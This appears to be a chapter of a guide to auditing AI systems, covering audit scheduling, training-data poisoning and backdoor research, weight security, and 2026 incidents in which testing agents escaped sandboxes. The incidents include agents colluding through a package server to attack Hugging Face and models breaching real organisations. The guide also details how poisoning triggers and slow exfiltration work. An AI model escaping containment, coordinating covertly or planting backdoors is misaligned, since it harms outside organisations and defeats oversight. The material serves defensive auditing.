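Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced such figures to their origins. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related papers. The book used data from large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, but the individual data points were never made public. Many later writers repeated the claim without new data. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sets of figures as if they all came from studies, but only Boehm's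 used real project data. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and the series from 1 to 1,000 had no stated source.

Other evidence is mixed. At one workshop, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that defects in large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not supply the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some kinds of non-critical defect took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

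Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each defect arose and when they removed it. Design errors took a median of 11 minutes each to fix when a review caught them at once and 13 when they survived until system testing. For requirements errors, the median rose from 13 minutes to 24, but repair times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix in an early review and 24 in unit testing, the testing of individual pieces of code.

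These results are strong evidence that projects like these do not see a hundredfold increase, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because the data vary so much that a real doubling could easily go undetected. The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all used a development method designed to reduce risk. The researchers did not account for the severity of defects. They accept that the effect may persist in very large systems or where an early design decision is hard to reverse.

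The most important limitation for an auditor is that the records stop before delivery. If a tester finds a security flaw in the hospital's assistant, the hospital pays only for the repair, but if an attacker finds it first, the hospital also has to deal with stolen data and frightened patients. Early discovery could therefore save a lot of money even if repairs cost the same at every stage.

### When repair means retraining

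A programmer can usually find and change the faulty lines of code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and there is rarely a single place to correct. The developer can put a filter or a cap around the model, train it further, or retrain it from an earlier saved copy.

Adding the cap takes about the same work at any time, but repeating the training takes more work the longer the flaw goes unnoticed. Suppose a 90-day training run takes in poisoned data on day 10. A developer who discovers this on day 15 has to repeat five days of training, while one who discovers it on day 90 has to repeat 80. Both figures assume the developer kept a clean copy of the model from day 10. Without one, the developer has to restart the whole run. The extra work caused by delay is proportional to the training done after the flaw, and no fixed multiplier applies.

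There is little public evidence about real cases. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found the model more deceptive than the previous version and more likely to act without permission. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, without repeating the earlier and often very expensive stages of training. Since the newer version did worse on these tests, an auditor shouldn't assume that a model keeps its good test results through further training.

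Late repairs to the surrounding systems can also be expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while OpenAI strengthened its research environments, with significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI adds in its own post that many workloads stayed paused until it could move them to environments that met the new standard. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much OpenAI would have saved by doing this work earlier.

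Some damage can't be repaired at any price. A company can't retrieve weights that a thief has copied, or withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. This is a better argument for early audits than the software figures, and it gives a more precise rule, which is that an audit should come before any step that nobody can undo. The model developer should therefore check the protection of the weights before training produces anything worth stealing, and the hospital should test the assistant before it can read real patients' emails.

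### Building a schedule

The hospital can build its audit schedule from the conclusions of its last audit. For each conclusion, it lists the facts the conclusion depends on, how often they change, and whether anyone would notice a change. It then reviews the slow-changing facts on fixed dates, sets an *audit trigger* (an event that requires a new full or partial audit) for those that change occasionally, and monitors those that change quickly.

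Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or six-monthly audits for governance, safety culture and incident response. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger reviews, and automated monitoring would cover the API's behaviour and changes in settings. They add that timing should depend on impact and uncertainty as well as on how quickly something changes. The assistant's mailbox permissions might change only once a year, for example, but a mistake there could expose every patient's email. Software can compare the permissions with the approved list every night at almost no cost, so the hospital should not wait for the annual audit.

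The annual audit covers what can't be checked by software, such as whether each party still performs its duties and whether the hospital's staff follow up on what they find in the logs. A good time for the audit is a few months before the software firm's contract is due for renewal, so the hospital can use the findings in negotiations. Monitoring covers settings, active keys, the model version and the number of cancellations. Each measure needs a limit and a named person who acts when the assistant exceeds it.

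Some triggers require more audit work than others. In the table below, a *spot check* repeats stored tests, a *partial audit* re-examines the controls that the change affects, and a *full audit* covers the whole list.

| Trigger | Size of audit |
|---|---|
| The firm edits its instructions or filters | Spot check with stored malicious emails |
| The supplier announces a new model version | Spot check, then a partial audit if results get worse |
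| The supplier reports that it has fixed a serious weakness | Spot check that repeats the original attack |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | Spot check that tries it on the assistant |
| The assistant gets a new tool, data source or permission | Partial audit, including the threat model, before the change takes effect |
| A new contractor takes over | Partial audit of accounts, keys, logs and duties |
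| The hospital fine-tunes the model on its own emails | Full audit, because the hospital becomes a developer |
| An attacker gets in | Partial audit if the cause is clear, full audit if it isn't |
| The hospital retires the assistant | Partial audit of deletion and cancelled keys |

A change needs only a line in the records if it gives attackers no new way in, gives the assistant no new powers, doesn't alter who controls access, and breaks none of the conditions in the last audit report. Spot checks normally come before installation, but the contractor should install an urgent security patch first and check it afterwards, because waiting would leave a known vulnerability open.

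A supplier's repairs are worth checking, because a report that something is fixed is not evidence that it is. In a pilot review in 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

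Model developers can combine dates and triggers in the same way. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its safety and security reports on its most capable models at least every six months, as part of its commitments under EU rules. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

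### When the supplier changes the model without notice

A change can trigger an audit only if someone knows about it, and a supplier can replace the model behind an API without changing the model's name. The software firm should therefore request a fixed model version wherever the supplier offers one, and the contractor should log any version number returned with the model's answers.

A daily test can reveal changes that the version number doesn't. Suppose the contractor sends 20 stored malicious emails every day to a copy of the assistant with a dummy calendar, and on average one of them gets an appointment cancelled. A model's answers vary, so two successes on one day mean little. If the hospital investigates whenever four or more emails succeed, chance will cause a false alarm on about 1.6% of days, or roughly six times a year. If a silent change raises the success rate from 5% to 25%,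 four or more will succeed on about 77% of days, and the hospital has about a 95% chance of noticing within two days. These figures assume that the emails succeed or fail independently. The test would still miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the 20 emails. The firm could run the test once for all its customers, but would then miss problems that depend on the hospital's own settings.

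When the hospital discovers an unannounced change to the model, it should assume that every finding that depended on the old model no longer holds. Until new tests are complete, the assistant can draft bookings for a receptionist to approve, or the firm can go back to the old version if it is still available. The new tests should be as thorough as those done before the assistant's first use, because the 20 daily emails only signal that something has changed.

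The hospital should then find out whether the software firm knew. If so, the firm failed to tell the hospital; otherwise, it needs better terms from the model developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but there is no agreed definition of a significant change, so each contract needs its own. A workable definition would cover any change to the model's weights or to the developer's built-in instructions or filters.

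### What a check at each change is worth

A rough calculation can show whether these small checks are worthwhile. Suppose the assistant changes six times a year, and each change has a 10% chance of opening a serious hole. The changes then open an average of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 serious holes a year. If the only audit is annual and the changes are spread evenly over the year, each hole stays open for half a year on average. The exposure is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 hole-years, where one hole-year is one serious hole open for a year.

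Suppose the hospital also checks each change before it takes effect and catches 80% of the holes. The remaining 20%, or 0.12 holes, stay open until the annual audit, so the exposure falls to 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 hole-years.

| Schedule | Exposure per year |
|---|---|
| One audit a year | 0.30 hole-years |
| Two evenly spaced audits a year | 0.15 hole-years |
| One audit a year and a check before each change | 0.06 hole-years |
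| The same, but each check comes two weeks after the change | 0.08 hole-years |
| The same as the third row, but two of the six changes are silent | 0.14 hole-years |

The hospital would need five full audits a year to reach 0.06 with full audits alone. Six spot checks replace four of those audits, so they are cheaper if each costs less than two-thirds of a full audit. A spot check should cost far less than that. In the last row, two changes the hospital doesn't hear about more than double the exposure.

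The calculation assumes that the annual audit finds every remaining hole and that someone repairs it the same day. If the audit also catches only 80%, some holes last into a second or third year, and the exposure rises to 0.45 hole-years with annual audits alone and 0.09 with the checks. Both figures still assume that the audit and the checks miss different things. If both use the same stored emails, a hole that one misses will probably get past the other and could stay open for years, so the annual auditor should bring new attacks.

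The 10% is also a guess. The hospital can replace it with its own record of how often checks find something serious, but a dozen checks would still leave a wide margin of error. A new tool that can open patient records is far more likely to create a serious hole than a small edit to the firm's instructions, and it deserves more of the testers' time.

Attackers have more opportunity the longer security holes stay open, but the number of breaches also depends on how quickly attackers find the holes. If they need months, an extra audit halfway through the year could prevent many breaches. If automated attacks find a new hole within a day, the extra audit will usually come too late, so changes have to be checked before they go live.

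## Auditing training data, the training process and model weights

The model developer trained the model behind the hospital's assistant before the software firm began building the product, so this part of the audit takes place at the developer. The auditor starts with the data, because an attacker can reach it before training begins.

### Tracing the training data

The auditor picks records at random from the training data and asks where and when each one was collected. For a web page, ETSI recommends recording at least the address and the time of collection, so that the developer can later check whether a reported poisoning attack reached its data. ETSI only recommends this detail, so a developer that records just "public web pages, 2025" might still claim to meet the standard. If someone then reported that attackers had altered 300 pages of a particular website in March, the developer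 could not tell from its records whether it had collected the altered pages.

If the developer can trace all of 300 randomly chosen records, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the developer can trace at least 99% of the data. This holds only if the auditor chooses the records.

Data also changes between collection and training. Staff and software remove duplicates, correct labels, convert formats and add artificial examples, and at each step an insider or a faulty script could alter what the model learns. Google calls the record of datasets, changes and resulting models *lineage*. *Provenance* also covers the machines involved and the cryptographic signatures on inputs and outputs. For each step, the auditor lists the accounts that could alter the data and asks why each one needs that access, because an attacker who stole the password to just one of them could poison every model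 that uses the same data store.

The auditor also compares hashes from before and after each step. Hashes matter most when a dataset is just a list of web addresses, because whoever controls a page can replace its contents after the list's compilers have looked at it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% (around 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images, this way for about $60. The auditor has to check when the developer calculated a hash, because a hash in the original list would expose the swap, while one calculated after the download would only confirm that the developer had kept the poisoned version intact.

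Some of the data comes from people, who label examples or rate the model's answers. The auditor can compare how different raters scored the same examples and check whether the developer includes examples with known answers to catch careless or dishonest raters. If an outside supplier provides the labels, it should be able to show which account produced each one. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback, a step that is easy to forget once the original dataset has passed.

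### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that the size of a large training set offers some protection against poisoning. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, poisoning a large model would take an enormous number of documents. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, so that a model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger.

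The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, roughly how improbable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200.

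An auditor can check the developer's records by sampling the training data, but will almost never find so few poisoned documents that way. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

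The study does not show that 250 documents are enough to teach any model any behavior. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive a realistic version of the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

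A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train those models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the largest model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string in something the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. Counting any success in 32 attempts gives a higher rate than a single attempt would, but a real agent would meet the trigger many times.

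The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on capability tests, and almost never issued the command without the trigger. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests, though that figure comes from a single training run.

It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack became more effective as models grew. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its poison, planted in public discussions, made models favour one name over another. After further training, the larger models kept under 15% of this effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. The results may differ because the attacks do. Training on clean data has many chances to correct a general preference, but it may never affect a rule that applies only when a trigger appears.

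Auditors should not treat 250 as a pass mark either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which studied fine-tuning, found that the amount of clean data also matters, and that clean data can sometimes help a model learn a backdoor. One small model failed to learn a backdoor from 15,000 poisoned examples alone. In another series of runs, 1,500 poisoned examples mixed with clean ones produced peak success rates of 42% to 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. A developer who says that a few bad documents would have no effect among billions of good ones is assuming something these experiments contradict.

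### Inside the training process

An attacker who can change the training process can compromise a model even if its data is clean. The auditor asks for a list of everyone who can start a training run, edit its code, change the mix of data or read the results, and compares the list with the permissions set on the machines. Google advises giving each training job access only to the data it needs, because a compromised job that can write to the data store could poison future models.

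ETSI requires separate environments for development and tuning, enforced by technical controls, and allows non-public training data only in those environments. An auditor can test this by borrowing the account of an employee on an unrelated team and trying to open the training data. The model must also be unable to bypass the controls, which becomes a bigger concern once the developer runs it as an agent.

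During training, the developer regularly saves *checkpoints*, copies of the weights from which it can resume after a failure. According to Google, these files typically hold only numbers, so a checkpoint doesn't show which data or code produced it. The developer therefore needs a separate record that links each checkpoint's hash to the versions of the code and data, with a digital signature that reveals later changes. The auditor traces a model that customers use today back through these records to the training run that produced it.

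Gaps often appear when a model file changes hands or format. At the end of training, staff choose a checkpoint, convert it and move it to a store from which applications load it. Conversion changes the file's hash even when nothing is wrong, so the developer should sign the file before and after conversion. Google mentions a scenario in which one malicious model infects a conversion service and corrupts the other models that pass through it. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, lists the integrity of model files among the controls for all four phases of the lifecycle, from design to operation. The auditor should also compare the file on the machines that serve customers with the one the developer signed.

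Third-party components bring other people's mistakes into the training process. Most developers train with ready-made software libraries, and many start from a model that someone else trained. Google points out that these libraries include functions for reading files and sending data over networks, which an attacker could combine to steal passwords or training data. If someone has added a backdoor to a part of the model's code that it depends on, the developer might have to retrain the model completely to remove it.

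A good way to test all these records is to invent an emergency. The auditor tells the developer that one version of a library was malicious between 3 February and 1 March and asks which models it affected. A developer with sound records can answer within hours. If staff have to ask colleagues to work out the answer, the records are inadequate, even if the written procedures are excellent.

### Looking for a backdoor afterwards

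Much of this work would be unnecessary if auditors could inspect a finished model and rule out a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of why that is hard. The researchers trained a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, then poisoned the training so that it would agree with the user whenever a question began with "Quartz ledger:". In a working backdoor of this kind, the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that achieve their aim, is close to 100%. On questions without the phrase, accuracy stays at about 88%, the same as before, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase sees nothing unusual.

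In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training may not help either. Their "sleeper agents" were models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, which could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions. A range of safety training methods failed to remove these backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the models as passing standard safety evaluations. The researchers had inserted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, so the result did not show that an outsider could insert one by posting text on the web. Hu and colleagues' experiments have since made that more plausible.

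Detection has improved since then. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It then looks for phrases that dominate the model's attention (the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts) and make its output unusually predictable. An incomplete version of the trigger often works too, which makes the search easier.

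*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a backdoor, a clean scan would reduce that to about 1.3%, assuming the scanner misses 5 in 41 and never raises a false alarm. This reduction is useful but applies only to backdoors like those in the test. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

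Other methods give an auditor leads. When the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was applied to a copy of a sleeper agent, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they were close to the real trigger, and a red team could have continued from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites tools that read a model's internal activity and recognise with very high accuracy when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal signals separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger, and the models had only 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

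An auditor should scan the model for backdoors where possible, report which kinds the scan can find, and put more weight on the records of how the developer made the model than on the scan results.

### Evidence that disappears

Many of these records exist only during training. Google notes that developers generally keep checkpoints temporarily and retain only the latest. Web pages change or disappear, access logs expire, and contractors who labelled data move to other jobs. An auditor who arrives a month after training may find a finished model and a set of policies, but little evidence of whether the developer followed those policies when training the model.

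The auditor and the developer should agree before the training run which evidence to keep. The developer should keep a hash of every checkpoint, which takes up almost no space, and a few full checkpoints from different stages, so that investigators can narrow down when a suspicious behaviour appeared. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason to keep checkpoints from different stages, as it found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes during training. Access logs should go straight to a store that the training team can't edit.

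Each full checkpoint is another copy of the weights that someone could steal. Keeping two or three encrypted copies disconnected from the network seems a fair compromise.

An auditor has to observe some parts of the training process as they happen. Records can show that two people approved a change to the training code, but only by visiting can an auditor find out that one of them always approves changes without reading them. An auditor would learn more from one or two unannounced visits during a long training run than from a week of interviews afterwards.

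### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, focuses on the weights because they combine the developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing power in one asset. A thief who copies them can use the model almost without restraint, and none of the developer's filters or usage limits will apply.

The auditor first counts the copies of the model weights. Besides those on the training machines, there may be copies on servers in several countries, in backups, on researchers' test machines and with a cloud host. The developer's list of copies should match the results of an independent search of its storage. Any copy found only by the search has probably not been subject to the normal controls.

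Next, the auditor lists who and what can read each copy of the weights. A developer may say that five engineers have access but forget the backup program, the monitoring software and dozens of automated jobs. Anyone who can edit one of those jobs can use it to read the weights, so far more than five people may have access.

The auditor also tests whether a large transfer would set off an alarm, using a file of random numbers as large as the weights. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the alarm sounds when more than 100 gigabytes leave in a day. The alarm would catch a thief who copied the weights quickly, but it would miss one who took 90 gigabytes a day and finished on the twelfth day. The auditor should therefore send the file once at full speed and once in small pieces over two weeks, with only one senior manager aware of the test. A strict limit on outgoing data is better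 still, because at 10 gigabytes a day the theft would take 100 days.

Insiders are harder to test for because they have legitimate access. The main protection is to require two people for any export of weights. The auditor can check this by asking an engineer to try exporting a harmless file alone. The auditor should also compare active accounts with the list of people who have left, including contractors' staff.

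Attackers can steal the knowledge of how to make a model even if its files are protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes 44 ways to steal a developer's research ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of these ideas can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. An auditor should state whether the audit covers this knowledge or only the weights.

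### RAND's five security levels

How strong these protections need to be depends on who might try to steal the weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers a system could probably stop.

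| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

The scale makes a vague claim such as "industry-leading security" easier to question. A developer that claims SL3 is admitting that a determined state could probably steal its model. A stated level also needs a date, because Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* predicts that AI models will make less-resourced attackers more capable.

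There is little public evidence of which security level the leading developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in May 2025, the speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that none of this was publicly stated. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. These are outsiders' judgements, and no leading developer appears to have published an independent auditor's finding that it meets a given level.

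The same commentary reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Nothing in the commentary suggests that the group copied the model's weights, but the case shows why an auditor should examine contractors' accounts as closely as employees'.

SL5 is further away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading developers does not reach it. The task force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which requires much earlier preparation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of the requirements. According to a summary by the research programme MATS, this version concentrates on measures that take years to plan, such as constructing buildings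 and buying hardware. If a developer hopes to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, an auditor should review its plans for a new data centre before construction starts.

After studying the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND identified four elements of a working compliance regime: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The five levels help with the requirements but don't enforce them. Verification is largely missing, and until it improves, buyers should treat any stated level as an estimate.

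### Controls that exist only on paper

Some developers pass audits because the auditor looked only at documents. Suppose a developer has a complete policy, signed by its chief executive, that requires two people to approve every export of model weights. The auditor asks for the last ten approvals and receives them. But the storage system's log shows 14 exports in the same period, so four took place without approval. If the developer has no such log, the auditor can't tell whether the policy works, and should state this in the report instead of passing the developer based on the policy's wording.

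An empty list of incidents may mean that nobody attempted anything prohibited, or that the logging failed. The auditor can test this by getting permission to perform a prohibited action, then checking whether it appears in the log and whether anyone responds.

When a vendor supplies a detection report, the auditor should also ask how many models the vendor tested, how large they were and whether the testers knew the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its method on a single model, with 40 responses to five prompts. Even a perfect score on such a small test would be weak evidence that the method works on a different model with a different backdoor.

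### Who answers, and what the hospital can ask for

Under the control rule, the model developer is accountable for most of the controls at this stage. A data supplier is accountable for how it collected and labelled the data and for delivering it unaltered. A cloud host is accountable for the security of its buildings, for isolating customers from one another and for its own staff's access to the machines. ETSI recommends that developers write contracts with cloud hosts that support its requirements, but because this is only a recommendation, an auditor should read the contract. Unless it gives the developer the right to see who entered the server room, nobody outside the cloud company can check who had physical access to the machines.

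A developer that uses suppliers still has a duty to check them. If it buys a million labelled examples from the cheapest bidder and never tests them, it should be accountable for the result, even if the bidder committed fraud.

The hospital can't run Microsoft's scanner on a model that it reaches only through an API, but it can put a few precise questions to the developer through the software firm:

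- Which attackers do the protections for the weights assume, and which outside auditor tested them, and when?
- Can the developer trace its public training data to an address and a date?
- Has anyone scanned the current version for backdoors, and with what method?
- How soon will the developer tell customers if it discovers poisoned data or a theft?

A refusal to answer is informative. If the firm uses an open-weight model instead, it can run a scanner itself, but it may know even less about the training data.

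The hospital's best protection is a check that it controls itself. Hu and colleagues argue that, because nobody can guarantee clean data, it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out, for example by limiting it to approved actions or asking a person to confirm risky ones. The hospital's cap on cancellations already works this way, whether an injected instruction or a backdoor causes the cancellations.

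## Auditing internal use and test environments before release

Long before developers sell a model, their staff have it write code, help with research and take tests of its abilities. This *internal use* can involve broad permissions, access to company systems and fewer safeguards than the version customers get. To measure how well a model can hack, for example, testers turn off the filters that would stop it. The test environment is then the main barrier between the model and other people's computers.

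An audit at release comes too late for models that are first used or tested internally, and some of these models are never released. The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains that each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct route to the internet. However, the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI ran the environment itself, so it was responsible for checking the boundary. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),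 the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package server.

The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they used the package server as a message board. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated at OpenAI's request and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

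OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package server | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
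| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and investigated |

Hugging Face found the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably been involved. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

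An auditor should examine the decision to resume testing most closely. In what looked like a prompt and competent repair, responders had removed a shared password and blocked the flaw they knew about. But they had not established what the agents were using the server for, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Blocking one flaw isn't enough when the agents still have the same reason to look for another.

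OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The requirement covers all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already improved the monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

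### The breaches from Irregular's environment

Irregular, a security company, builds and runs hacking tests for several leading developers. In a *capture-the-flag* test, a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told its models in prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. It concedes that carefully checking every internet path before testing would have helped reveal the problem.

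Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, the test's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Another model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that its target was real.

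Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

The earliest of these three breaches dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that the company's account gave no reason to think its own systems would ever have caught them. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, older breach from January, which it had found only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

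Other developers used the same contractor. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta was also affected. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access through the evaluator's misconfiguration and exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model altered that company's internal systems, and it has not released a full incident report.

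Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how the name clash arose. The company normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone, but it missed a little-known domain. It typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. Irregular disabled the test, is expanding its manual review of what models do, and plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. The documentation may help most, because someone will have to state whether the test has internet access.

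The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem but noticed it much sooner. It had given models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In tests that began on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another company used outside accounts and services without permission. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI heard about it on 3 August.

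### A checklist for unreleased models

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic follows the same practices. The checklist below draws on them and on the failures at OpenAI and Irregular.

| Check | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Models in use | Compares the developer's list of running unreleased models with its computing records |
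| Isolation | Tries to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox, then reviews attempts by the model to escape |
| Outbound connections | Lists every server the sandbox can reach, and everything those servers can reach |
| Credentials | Searches the environment for keys and finds out what each one opens |
| Scope | Checks that the prompt states what is off limits and that invented names belong to nobody |
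| Contractors | Repeats these checks in the contractor's environment |
| Live monitoring | Stages a harmless breach and times the response |
| Authority to stop | Asks the person on duty at night to halt a practice run without calling a manager |
| Notice to outsiders | Has staff rehearse telling an affected organisation what happened |

The list of running models is hard to get right. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the prototype's model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another copy still running. The list should include coding assistants and research agents as well as tests, and record which safeguards are off for each one and who approved turning them off.

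The auditor starts testing isolation with the simplest attempt, a request to an outside website, which would have exposed the open connection at Irregular. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed that test because the way out led through another server. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses and try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This trial should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. A few trials without an escape are weak evidence of isolation. If a model finds a way out in one run out of 10,000, there is only about a 1% chance that 100 trials will reveal it.

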